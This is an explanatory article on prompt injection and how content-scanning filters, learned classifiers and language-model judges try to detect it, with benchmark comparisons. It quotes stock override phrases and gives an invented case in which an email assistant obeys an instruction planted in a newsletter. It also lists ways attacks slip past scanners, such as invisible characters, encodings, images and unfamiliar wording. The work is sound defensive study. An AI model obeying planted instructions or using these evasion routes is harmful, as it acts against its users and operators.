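# Prompt injection detection by content scanning and the part of the adversarial-example threat it covers

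## Prompt injection and the filters meant to detect it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model, such as ChatGPT. An attacker writes text that makes the model follow instructions that neither the software's operator nor its user authorised. One defence is content scanning, in which a filter inspects text before the model receives it and flags anything that looks like an attack. Security companies sell these filters, and some are free to download. How well they protect depends on what the attacks contain, and the difficulty starts with how a language model processes text.

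### One stream of text

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. It adds that token to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

An application built on a model combines text from several sources into one prompt. The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, which might tell the model to answer only questions about train tickets. The user's request comes from the user, and there is often material that neither the operator nor the user wrote, such as a web page, a shared document, or the contents of an inbox. The application can label each part, but the labels are tokens too, and the model has no separate channel for commands.

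SQL injection is a similar, older problem with databases. An attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, into a field such as the surname box of a web form, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that the data is never run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns security staff not to expect the same solution for prompt injection. A language model does not separate commands from data as a database engine does, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

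### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In September 2022, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was given a text to translate and followed instructions in it instead. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He noted that people were already building products that added untrusted input to a prewritten prompt. He hoped for something like a parameterised query, with the instructions in one field and the data in another. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

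In direct prompt injection, as in Goodside's examples, the attacker's text goes in where the user's text goes. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text where the model will later read it, such as on a web page or in an email, without touching the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and gave the first systematic account of it, with demonstrations on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications. They classified the dangers by the harm done, from stolen data to falsified summaries, so that the scheme would outlast the techniques of the day. They noted that some systems at the time applied no input filter to retrieved text, and they thought the existing filters were "likely brittle" anyway.

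A user who injects instructions directly is working against the operator. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the catalogue of attacks on AI published by NIST, the US standards institute.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get something the model should refuse to give them. It needs no third party or planted text. People still confuse it with prompt injection; Willison (2024) complained of constantly seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. Reference works also disagree on the distinction. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak by its aim, getting round restrictions on the model's output, and prompt injection by its mechanism, joining untrusted text to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide that a nonprofit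 software-security foundation keeps up to date, counts a jailbreak as a prompt injection aimed at the model's safety training.

Some detection products also blur the distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking. Liu (2026) reports in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that Meta's detector Prompt Guard 1 returns separate probabilities for injection and jailbreak, and that Meta adds the two to score indirect injection. There may be good engineering reasons for this, but a filter could catch every jailbreak in a test collection and still miss an instruction planted in an email. A buyer who reads that a product detects "attacks" therefore needs to ask which kinds it detects.

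### A planted sentence in an inbox

Indirect injection matters most for agents. An agent is software that repeatedly prompts a model, carries out the actions the model selects and puts the results into the next prompt. It acts through tools, such as a mail search, a calendar or a web browser, and the results a tool returns are called tool output.

In an invented example, Ines runs a choir and has an email assistant that can search her mail and write to her calendar. One morning she asks it to summarise the day's messages. The application sends the model the operator's instructions, a description of the two tools and Ines's request. The model responds with a tool call to search for mail that arrived today, and the application runs it. The search returns three messages as a single tool output: a note that a tenor has a cold, a request for rent from the church hall, and a newsletter from a music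 shop. The application adds all three to the prompt.

Below the newsletter's special offers, the shop has added a sentence asking any assistant that handles the message to put its spring sale in the reader's calendar. The prompt now contains Ines's request, a sentence that reads like another request, and a description of a tool that can carry it out. The model makes a second tool call, and the application adds the entry. Ines gets an accurate summary of her mail, but a week later she doesn't know who put a sheet-music sale in her calendar.

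An attack that adds a stray calendar entry is a nuisance, but the same attack is much more serious when the tool can send mail. Greshake and colleagues were already considering assistants that read messages, access personal data and send messages. David C advises designers to judge the possible damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

The planted sentence is polite, and the sale would belong in the calendar if Ines had asked the assistant to add every event mentioned in her mail. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) makes the same point with an email that asks when a company will release its next product. The operator has told the assistant not to share project details with outsiders. The email is information to report if the user wants a summary of new mail, but it carries an instruction that conflicts with the operator's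 rule if the user wants the assistant to reply to new mail.

Kariyappa and Suh rank the sources of text by authority, with the operator first, then the user, then the earlier conversation, and tool output last. The ranking determines which instruction should take priority, but not whether a given email contains an instruction, since that depends on what the user asked for. A filter that receives only the email lacks the user's request, so it can only treat the same text the same way whatever the request was.

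In Ines's assistant, the scanner would sit between the mail search and the prompt and inspect the three messages before the model receives them. It would scan the text the user types to detect direct injection. Liu, who tested fifteen detectors on tool outputs, says the application can respond to a flag by dropping the output or by stopping the task and asking a person. OWASP adds a milder response, logging an alert.

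Each response to a flag has a drawback. If the application drops the output, Ines loses the messages about the tenor's cold and the rent as well as the newsletter, because all three came back together. If it stops and asks her, she has to read the mail she wanted summarised. If it only writes to a log, the sale goes into the calendar and somebody finds out afterwards. When the scanner flags nothing, the agent carries on as it would without a scanner.

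### Detectors among the other defences

Liu sorts the defences against indirect injection into three families. Detectors are separate programs that screen untrusted text. Some compare it with a fixed list of phrases and patterns, and others are small models trained on examples. Training changes the target model so that it follows the more authoritative source and ignores commands in data. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) cites several such methods. System design limits what untrusted text can cause, for instance by taking the calendar tool away from Ines's assistant while it handles mail from strangers.

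Detectors are popular largely because they are convenient. A company that rents its model from a supplier cannot retrain it, and redesigning an agent takes time and sacrifices features, but a detector, as Liu notes, requires no change to either the agent or the model. Detectors look for instructions to a model, which an adversarial example (an input altered so that a model gives a wrong output) need not contain.

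### How to score a detector

A learned detector usually gives each piece of text a score between 0 and 1 and flags any text that scores above a threshold chosen by its owner. Two rates describe how well it performs. The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. The same two rates apply to a scanner that works from a fixed list, though such a scanner often reports only a match or no match and so has no threshold to adjust.

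Suppose somebody tries a detector on 1,050 tool outputs, of which 50 contain a planted instruction. The counts here are invented.

| Threshold | Planted instructions flagged (of 50) | Detection rate | Harmless outputs flagged (of 1,000) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 90% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 60% | 10 | 1% |

Both rows describe the same detector. Raising the threshold stops it from flagging 90 harmless outputs but lets 15 more attacks through. A detection rate on its own is therefore nearly meaningless, because a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The detection rate and the false-positive rate also have different denominators, so neither can be worked out from the other. The sample of 50 attacks is small, so two extra misses would lower the detection rate by four percentage points.

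The rates also depend on the attacks in the collection. Most published figures come from static tests, in which the evaluator runs the detector on a fixed set of known attacks. These tests are easy to run, and other people can repeat them, but real attackers aren't limited to the set. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, for example by rewording a message after the first version fails.

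Defences can perform much worse against adaptive attacks than against static ones. Kariyappa and Suh had language models check their own inputs and draft answers for conflicts between instructions. On OpenAI's GPT-5.3, the checks cut the rate of non-compliant answers by up to 86% under static attacks and by 45% under adaptive ones. These figures measure the model's final behaviour, not detection rates, and come from one kind of monitor. Liu used only static attacks from public benchmarks and treats the resulting detection rates as upper bounds, reasoning that an attacker who targeted a particular detector would lower them.

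Vassilev and colleagues want anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it too. They concede that this is slow and difficult, and they blame the difficulty for a familiar pattern in which a new defence looks very strong until somebody tries an attack its designers had not foreseen.

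## What pattern-based scanning can and cannot recognise

A pattern-based scanner's list can contain plain phrases and regular expressions. A regular expression is a formula that describes a set of strings. For example, `colou?r` matches both "colour" and "color".

Two publicly documented products show how this works. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many model suppliers, offers its customers a free scanner that checks requests on the way. PromptShield's *Overview* introduces an open-source library that programmers build into their own software. The makers of both are fairly frank about what their rules miss.

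### From raw text to a match

By default, OpenRouter scans the text of every message in a request to a model, including the operator's instructions, the user's words, the model's earlier answers and the text of tool results. It also scans the arguments of tool calls, which are the details the model fills in to use a tool, such as the title and date of a calendar entry, when they arrive as text strings. A customer can limit the scan to the user's messages. That would be a poor setting for Ines's email assistant, because the sentence about the spring sale arrived in mail search results, which would no longer be scanned.

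A rule written for one spelling of a phrase will miss others, so scanners also make a normalised copy of the text, with trivial differences removed. The detector described in PromptShield's *Injection Pattern Detector* converts text to lower case and removes punctuation and spacing, so a phrase in capitals, or with a gap after every letter, looks the same as the plain version. It applies its rules to both the original and the normalised text, and because it works line by line, it can report where a match is.

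OpenRouter's scanner makes more elaborate copies of the text. It removes characters that take up no room on the screen, strips accents, and replaces identical-looking letters from other alphabets with Latin ones. It also allows for some misspellings and decodes blocks of Base64 and hexadecimal, two ways of writing text as letters and digits that people can't read at a glance. The scanner uses these copies only for matching, so normalisation never changes the text that goes to the model.

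Every step of this kind catches more disguised phrases but also risks flagging more ordinary writing. OpenRouter therefore counts a misspelled phrase only if the corrected version matches one of its exact rules, so tolerating typos does not add new phrases to the list. PromptShield flags look-alike letters only where a single word mixes alphabets, because many Russian letters look Latin and a rule against each of them would flag an ordinary Russian email.

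The list of phrases can be very short. PromptShield has four phrase rules, which look for text telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, reveal its system prompt, disable its guardrails (safety restrictions) or override its system instructions. It rates the first two as critical severity and the other two as high.

### From a match to a decision

PromptShield reports the category, severity and exact location of a match but doesn't change the text, so the surrounding program has to decide how to handle it. Its developer calls it "a detector engine, not a sanitizer" and argues that cleaning up text without knowing its context is dangerous.

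OpenRouter offers three responses to a match. In flag mode, the scanner records the match and forwards the request unchanged. In redact mode, it replaces the matching words with a placeholder and forwards the rest. In block mode, it rejects the request before it reaches the model. If several policies apply to one request, the strictest takes effect.

When a match appears only in the normalised copy, it has no exact counterpart in the original, so the scanner redacts the whole segment. A false alarm of this kind can remove a long passage of the user's text. OpenRouter advises customers to start in flag mode and check how often the rules match their own traffic. Customers can report a false alarm, but doing so does not unblock the request.

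### What rules are good at

Besides known phrases, rules are good at finding concealed text. A person sees a web page as the browser draws it, but a model receives tokens made from the underlying characters, some of which are invisible. The rules in PromptShield's *Invisible Character Detection* treat an invisible character inside a word as a strong sign of manipulation. They assign a low severity to a stray one elsewhere, which seems right because some invisible characters have legitimate uses. For example, many emoji consist of simpler emoji joined by a zero-width character.

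The rules in PromptShield's *Smuggling Detector* flag Base64 that decodes to readable text, as well as comments and empty links that a reader of the rendered page would not see. They don't check the meaning of the decoded text. A recipe in Base64 would trigger the same rule as an injection, so a flag is only a reason to look at the text.

Rules are also fast. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, measured a median of 0.63 milliseconds per text for an engine with 93 regular expressions. (The Model Context Protocol is a standard way of connecting models to tools.) When their system also used a language model on the same computer for a second check, the request took about 2.5 seconds on average.

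The other main advantage of pattern-based scanning is that every flag can be explained, whereas a learned detector's score comes with no such explanation. The design principles in PromptShield's *Threat Model* require each detection to be traceable to a specific rule. The same text and rules always give the same result, and a developer who gets a complaint can find the rule responsible and change it.

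Rules also make a good search tool because matching them takes little computation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigated how common planted instructions already are on the web. The researchers judged learned detectors too computationally demanding for 1.2 billion web addresses, so they compiled 3,963 known phrases and variants and used an algorithm that looks for all of them in one pass through the text. With two smaller sources added, they had 31,206 matches and accepted 15,387 as genuine after a review.

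Just over half of the accepted cases were in HTTP headers, which are lines that a web server sends before the page and browsers do not display. The team accepted every header match as genuine, reasoning that such phrases do not normally appear there. After review, they accepted only about a third of the matches found elsewhere. The rejected matches included tutorials, documentation, source code and news articles about prompt injection.

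Google's threat intelligence teams had the same trouble in a similar search, described in *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026). Most of their raw matches were harmless, many in research papers and security articles. They used Gemini, Google's model, to assess whether each suspicious passage was out of place on its page, and people then checked the results. A false match in a search like this takes some of a reviewer's time, whereas a scanner in front of a live assistant might wrongly block a user's email.

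Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates account for 95% of their cases, which is encouraging for rule writers. But they searched for known phrases, so they were unlikely to find unfamiliar wordings. They call their total a lower bound because their phrase list can miss heavily disguised text and text in other languages.

### The same words, authorised or not

According to PromptShield's documentation, the injection detector does not analyse the writer's intent, use an AI model or consider the rest of the conversation. It also does not cover "semantic injection attempts", presumably attacks that convey an instruction without using any of the known phrases. Developers can catch some of these by adding new wordings to the rules as they discover them. However, no list of rules can determine whether an instruction is authorised, because the wording does not contain that information.

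If Ines tells her assistant, "Send the rehearsal schedule to the whole choir," that is an ordinary request. If the same sentence arrives in a stranger's email and the assistant acts on it, it is an injection. If it arrives in an email from the choir's secretary, after Ines has told the assistant to do whatever the secretary asks, it is authorised. A rule that receives only the sentence must give the same answer in all three cases, so it gets at least one wrong.

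Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, tested whether a regular-expression filter could distinguish a harmless passage from a hijacked one when both contained the same sentence. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents for a model to use in its answer.) For example, "Delete all previous output" is harmless in a disk utility's manual but malicious in a news item that an assistant has fetched. A language model generated 120 such pairs of passages, and the filter classified both passages correctly in 17.5% of them. Since the shared sentence was identical, those successes must have come from other words in the passages. Rai designed the pairs to be hard for such filters, so the figure does not show how well they work on everyday mail.

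A scanner can also flag text that only warns about attacks. If a security manual tells staff to look out for the words "ignore previous instructions", a rule that searches for that phrase will flag the manual, even though the rule is working as intended. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, calls this the problem of use versus mention, because an attacker uses the phrase while the manual mentions it. The owner could exempt the phrase, but that would also disable the rule for attacks.

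The music shop's newsletter gets past the scanner for the opposite reason. It contains a polite request for a calendar entry and doesn't mention earlier instructions, system prompts or guardrails, so none of PromptShield's four phrase rules would match it. A rule against requests to put events in calendars would catch it, but would also block a good share of Ines's invitations.

### How rule-based scanners scored in 2026

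Published tests often report precision, the share of flagged items that really are attacks, and F1, which is twice the product of precision and detection rate, divided by their sum. F1 is low whenever either precision or detection rate is low.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark published in September, tests a simple set of rules alongside seven detectors. The rules flag any prompt that matches one of four kinds of text: instructions to override earlier ones, attempts to extract the system prompt, invitations to play a role, and signs of encoding. On the held-out test of 3,918 prompts, the rules flagged about 72 of the 2,070 injections and none of the harmless prompts, giving a precision of 1.0, a detection rate of 0.035 and an F1 of 0.067.

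Shire and Kim then tried the rules on 1,472 harmless security-related prompts, which they had selected or written to be difficult. The rules flagged 337 (23%). They were more than six times as likely to flag a harmless prompt from this set as a real injection from the main test.

Shire and Kim wrote these rules as a simple lower bound, finalised them before the evaluation and did not adjust them to the results, so 3.5% is not an estimate of what a commercial scanner would catch. That figure is still surprisingly low, because 29% of the benchmark's injections are explicit instructions to ignore earlier ones. Unless the test portion is very unusual, the rules must have missed most of those too.

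Other rule sets caught far more, as the table shows. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports figures for the rules in prompt-shield, a different project from PromptShield.

| Test | Rules | Attacks flagged | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shire and Kim | Patterns of four kinds | 3.5% | None in the main test; 23% of security-related prompts |
| Corll | 75 patterns | 14.1% | Not stated (precision 99.2%) |
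| Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş | 93 patterns, run alone | 61.1% | 6.1% |
| Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş | Rule module inside their full system | 83.5% | 52.7% |
| Munirathinam | prompt-shield, rules only | 63.0% | None of eight clean prompts |
| Rai | Regular-expression filter | 68.8% | 12.9% |

These numbers don't give a fair ranking of the rule sets, because each test used its own collection of attacks. Munirathinam's 63.0%, for example, is an overall figure for 8,276 attack prompts from three public benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of explicit overrides and about 99% of attempts to extract data, averaged across the benchmarks, but only about 37% of subtler indirect injections, in which the planted instruction looks like a legitimate task. The total also includes prompts meant to elicit toxic text. The rules caught none of these, and Munirathinam considers them out of scope. A test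 of the same scanner on overrides alone could give a detection rate above 90%.

Corll's precision figure of 99.2% doesn't fit the size of the test set. Detecting 14.1% of its 248 attacks means 35 correct flags. With no false alarms, precision would be 100%, and a single false alarm would reduce it to 97.2%. The 99.2% figure may come from a larger collection. The low detection rate is the more important result, and Corll concludes from it that prompt injection is too varied for static rules.

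The two rows from Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş can be compared with each other because both rule sets processed the same 5,000 records. While auditing CASCADE, their own layered defence, they discovered that its rule module was not the engine they had tested separately. The module caught more attacks than that engine but flagged more than half of the harmless records. Many records consisted of a text inside a fixed wrapper that imitated a tool call. The module flagged all 747 harmless records with a wrapper and only 54 of the 774 without one, so it seems to have reacted largely to the wrapper. They had also developed the system on the same records, and they warn that none of their figures estimates performance on new data.

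So rules are predictable only if the owner knows which ones are running, and here even the developers had been mistaken about that.

### What never reaches the scanner

A scanner can match only the text it receives. OpenRouter's scanner does not inspect files, images or audio. Text in some model suppliers' own formats for search results, documents and tool results can also reach the model unscanned. OpenRouter says its list of exceptions is incomplete. It calls pattern screening "a filter, not a security boundary" and tells customers to keep permission checks and human approval at the point where tools run.

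If the music shop had sent its newsletter as a picture, a text scanner would have had no characters to compare, although many models can read words in images and could have read the sentence about the sale. A voice message also contains no text to scan. An application can transcribe it and scan the transcript, but the scan then depends on an accurate transcription.

Some detectors also check only the start of a text. CASCADE includes a guard intended for the answers from a tool-using application, and it receives only the first 100 characters of each text. The test data of Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş contained no such answers, so the system ran the guard on incoming requests instead. In the run without a second check by a language model, the guard caused 27 refusals, and 23 of the refused requests were harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password. Learned detectors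 have length limits too, and two that Shire and Kim trained take at most 256 and 512 tokens. A limit of 100 characters is hard to justify for rules, which take so little compute to run.

The scanner also needs to check the same version of a page that the model receives. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, about 70% of the planted instructions were in places that a browser does not display, such as headers, comments and metadata. An application that gives the model all of this material but scans only the visible text will miss those instructions. If it scans everything but gives the model only the visible text, it will raise alarms about instructions that the model never receives.

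## Detectors that learn from examples

Somebody has to write each rule in a rule-based detector, and nobody had written one that matched the music shop's newsletter. A learned detector uses a model trained on examples instead of a list of phrases. Its developer collects texts, labels each one as an attack or as harmless, and runs a training program that adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Whether the detector flags the newsletter depends largely on which texts the developer collected.

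### From labelled examples to a score

The simplest learned detectors work from word counts. Training gives each word and each pair of adjacent words a weight, positive if the word or pair is typical of the attacks and negative if it is typical of the harmless texts. To score a new text, the detector adds up the weights of the words and pairs in it, usually counting rare ones more heavily. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the total z into a score between 0 and 1, with a total of zero giving 0.5.

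Most published detectors are small language models. The developer takes a model already trained on a large amount of general text, adds an output for the score, and continues training it on the labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. If the model gives an attack the score p, the penalty is −log p. For a harmless text, it is −log(1 − p). A badly wrong score therefore adds far more to the total penalty than a slightly wrong one. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce this total. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned PIGuard, an open detector with 184 million parameters, on three passes through 31,998 texts, half of which contained a planted instruction.

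A language model represents texts with similar meanings in similar ways, so a fine-tuned model can flag a wording that wasn't in its training data. For example, the shop could ask an assistant to "pop the sale in the diary" or "make a note of the date" for its reader. These requests share almost no words, so a fixed list would need an entry for each.

*RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, describes a common way to run such a detector. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 scores each new tool output separately, and if an output is flagged at a threshold of 0.5, the application replaces the whole output with a short notice.

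Many of these models read at most 512 tokens at a time, which is a few hundred words. Some detectors ignore any text beyond that limit. For others, the application splits the text into segments, scores each one and keeps the highest score. Every extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm. If the detector flagged each harmless segment with probability p, independently of the others, it would flag a harmless document of n segments with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 20, that is about 18%.

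Szczepaniak and colleagues measured how document length affects false alarms in their own detector, which scores overlapping windows of 15 words. At the same threshold, it flagged 6.4% of harmless 20-word documents and all harmless 2,000-word documents. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, reports that no segment size gave existing detectors a good balance between misses and false alarms. Smaller segments reduced misses but substantially raised false alarms.

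A detector that receives only the text cannot know what the user asked for, which is also why the rules failed. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker, which returns advice to use the active voice. This advice is an instruction the user wanted, but a detector that looks for instructions in tool outputs may flag it.

Jia and colleagues therefore sort texts into three classes: those with an instruction that conflicts with the user's task, those with an instruction that serves it, and those with no instruction. Their detector uses the target model's attention, a measure of how strongly the model connects each token of the tool output with each token of the user's request. On their own benchmark, the detector made almost no errors, while Prompt Guard 2 missed between 70% and 100% of the indirect injections, depending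 on the subject area. However, a language model wrote that benchmark, and the detector was trained on part of it, which gave it an advantage over Prompt Guard 2. The detector did nearly as well on the tool-use part of a benchmark made by others, which is stronger evidence. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a company that rents its model doesn't normally have.

### Asking a language model what the user wanted

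A simpler way to take account of the request is to use a general language model as a judge, which requires no training on labelled attacks. The application sends the model the user's request and the tool output, and asks whether the output contains an instruction that goes beyond the request. If Ines asked for a summary of her mail, the judge should flag the newsletter's instruction to create a calendar entry. If she asked the assistant to add every event in her mail to the calendar, the judge should let the same newsletter through. A scanner that receives only the newsletter can't distinguish the two cases.

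Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SpanGuard*, divide the judge's work into two tasks: finding an instruction in the output and deciding whether the user authorised it. They found that small models struggle to do both at once on a full tool output. Their system first cuts the output into blocks wherever the text changes abruptly. It then gives a model with about 7 billion parameters one block at a time, with the user's request and the tool and field the block came from. The model decides whether the block tells the assistant to do something and, if so, whether the user's task covers it. An instruction from a third party counts as authorised only as far as the user delegated the decision, which is the right way to treat the choir secretary's email.

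The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the target model. Without a defence 30.8% of the attacks succeeded, and with SpanGuard 0.32% did. Much of the benefit came from separating the two decisions. When Wang and colleagues asked the judge directly whether a block was an injection, 18.3% of attacks succeeded, against 0.83% with the two-part question. (These are success rates for the attack, not detection rates.)

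They also tried judging each tool output as a whole. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only about 20% of the users' tasks while under attack, because the system threw away the useful text along with the planted sentence. When the system judged blocks instead, the agent completed 69%. SpanGuard was slower than PIGuard, adding 3.9 seconds compared with 0.04.

A judge's accuracy also depends heavily on how its instructions are worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested the same model with four versions of the instructions, and its detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The version that reached 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection, which would make it unusable on a mailbox.

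### Fifteen detectors on the outputs of simulated tools

Developers usually report how well a detector does on collections of prompts or documents, but an agent's detector has to read records, lists and confirmations from tools. Liu tested whether the published scores predict performance on that material. The test covered fifteen detectors, drawn from the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and from newer ones made for agents, and two language models used as judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

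Liu first needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo comes with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. Nobody had planted an injection in them, so all 339 outputs, from 97 tasks, were harmless. The same procedure on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, gave another 1,533 outputs from 675 tasks.

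For the attacks, Liu put AgentDojo's ready-made injections into places where an outsider could write, such as the description of a calendar event, and repeated the calls. Liu first searched each output for the planted text, but AgentDojo rearranges long passages when it formats them, so the search labelled every output with one type of attack as harmless. Liu then counted any output that differed from the clean run as injected.

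τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks, so Liu added them to product names, which a marketplace seller would write, and took the attacks from a separate benchmark called InjecAgent. A third collection, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with instructions inserted.

For each detector and collection, Liu set the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless texts and measured the detection rate at that threshold. An agent's detector reads far more harmless outputs than attacks, so a higher false-positive rate would soon make it a nuisance. Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless texts used in the test, which favours the detectors a little, because an owner has to choose the threshold in advance. The table gives the results for seven of the detectors and both judges.

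| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge: Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge: Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

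PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. An independent comparison in 2025 had praised its BIPIA score, but a buyer who chose it for that score would have got a detector that missed 98% of AgentDojo's attacks at this setting.

Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. None of these was statistically significant, though fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. With a correlation of 0.28, the two agent benchmarks rank about 64% of detector pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

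At its default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard flagged 73% of AgentDojo's attacks, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs in that test. So many harmless outputs had very high scores that, at the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of the attacks.

The judges did reasonably well on the two agent benchmarks, catching 54% to 78% of injections, but the best dedicated detectors caught more. Llama-3.1-8B can't have memorised AgentDojo, because its training data ends six months before the benchmark's release. Its 55.3% detection rate is rough (95% interval 27% to 75%), because a few harmless outputs with high scores make the threshold unstable.

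Sheltron, a small classifier, has an input for a trusted user goal. When Liu put the user's request there, Sheltron's detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's maker doesn't document this use, so the model may never have learned how to use the request.

All these percentages come from simulated tools that return tidy records from invented databases. Real web pages and long documents are messier, and Liu expects the absolute figures to be different in practice. The attacks were all fixed texts, and the test included no closed commercial detectors.

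### False alarms on harmless outputs

Liu also ran the detectors on the harmless outputs at their default thresholds and counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent has to change a password and pay a bill. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to the password tool's two-word confirmation. An application that dropped flagged outputs would have failed the task even though there was no attack.

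| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
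| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The share of blocked tasks is higher than the share of flagged outputs because a task usually involves several tool calls, and one false alarm is enough to stop it.

Detectors ranked much more consistently across the two agent benchmarks on false alarms (rank correlation 0.67) than on detection. False-alarm rates on ordinary prose, however, did not predict those on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but these low rates did not hold for tool outputs. An owner can easily measure a detector's false-alarm rate, since it takes only a sample of the agent's own harmless outputs and no attacks.

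Formatting causes many of the false positives. When Liu stripped the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in detection. Sheltron accepts a tag that states where a text came from, and changing the tag on τ-bench's outputs from a generic one to one for tool results cut its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. Both changes are worthwhile and take very little work. However, even without the field names, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at the stricter setting of a 1% false-positive rate.

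### How far the training data explains the results

Liu's explanation is that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form. The evidence is best for PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, the only two detectors whose makers publish enough for an outsider to check.

PIGuard's training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, some with attacks and some without. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu used only the test half, and none of those attacks turned up in PIGuard's data. But both halves came from the same generator, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of content. PIGuard's 95.1% therefore measures how well it recognises new examples of the kind of material it was trained on.

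Horizon-Labs trained its detector on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. Liu searched the five relevant datasets and found no attack text from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent, though the search could find only exact copies and may have missed paraphrases. The detector ranked first on both agent benchmarks, with no sign that it had memorized their attacks.

PIGuard also allows a more direct test of whether training on an attack's words helps a detector catch it, because its training data contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks. They appear there as short prompts, whereas Liu placed them inside τ-bench's product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing one of the other nine. Nine unfamiliar attacks are too few to rule out a small benefit from training, but a large one would have been visible.

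This comparison doesn't show whether training on full tool outputs would have helped PIGuard. Horizon-Labs suggests it would, but its detector is also newer and reads up to 2,048 tokens, while PIGuard reads 512. Szczepaniak and colleagues come closer to a controlled test by keeping the model and changing its training data. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, the original PIGuard caught 40.5% of the instructions they planted in ordinary documents but only 1.2% of those in AgentDojo's tool outputs. After they fine-tuned it on instructions placed in the middle of documents, it caught 80.9% in the tool outputs. The same generator supplied the instructions for training and testing, so the gain may not extend to unfamiliar attacks, but it does suggest that PIGuard could do the task and had lacked suitable examples.

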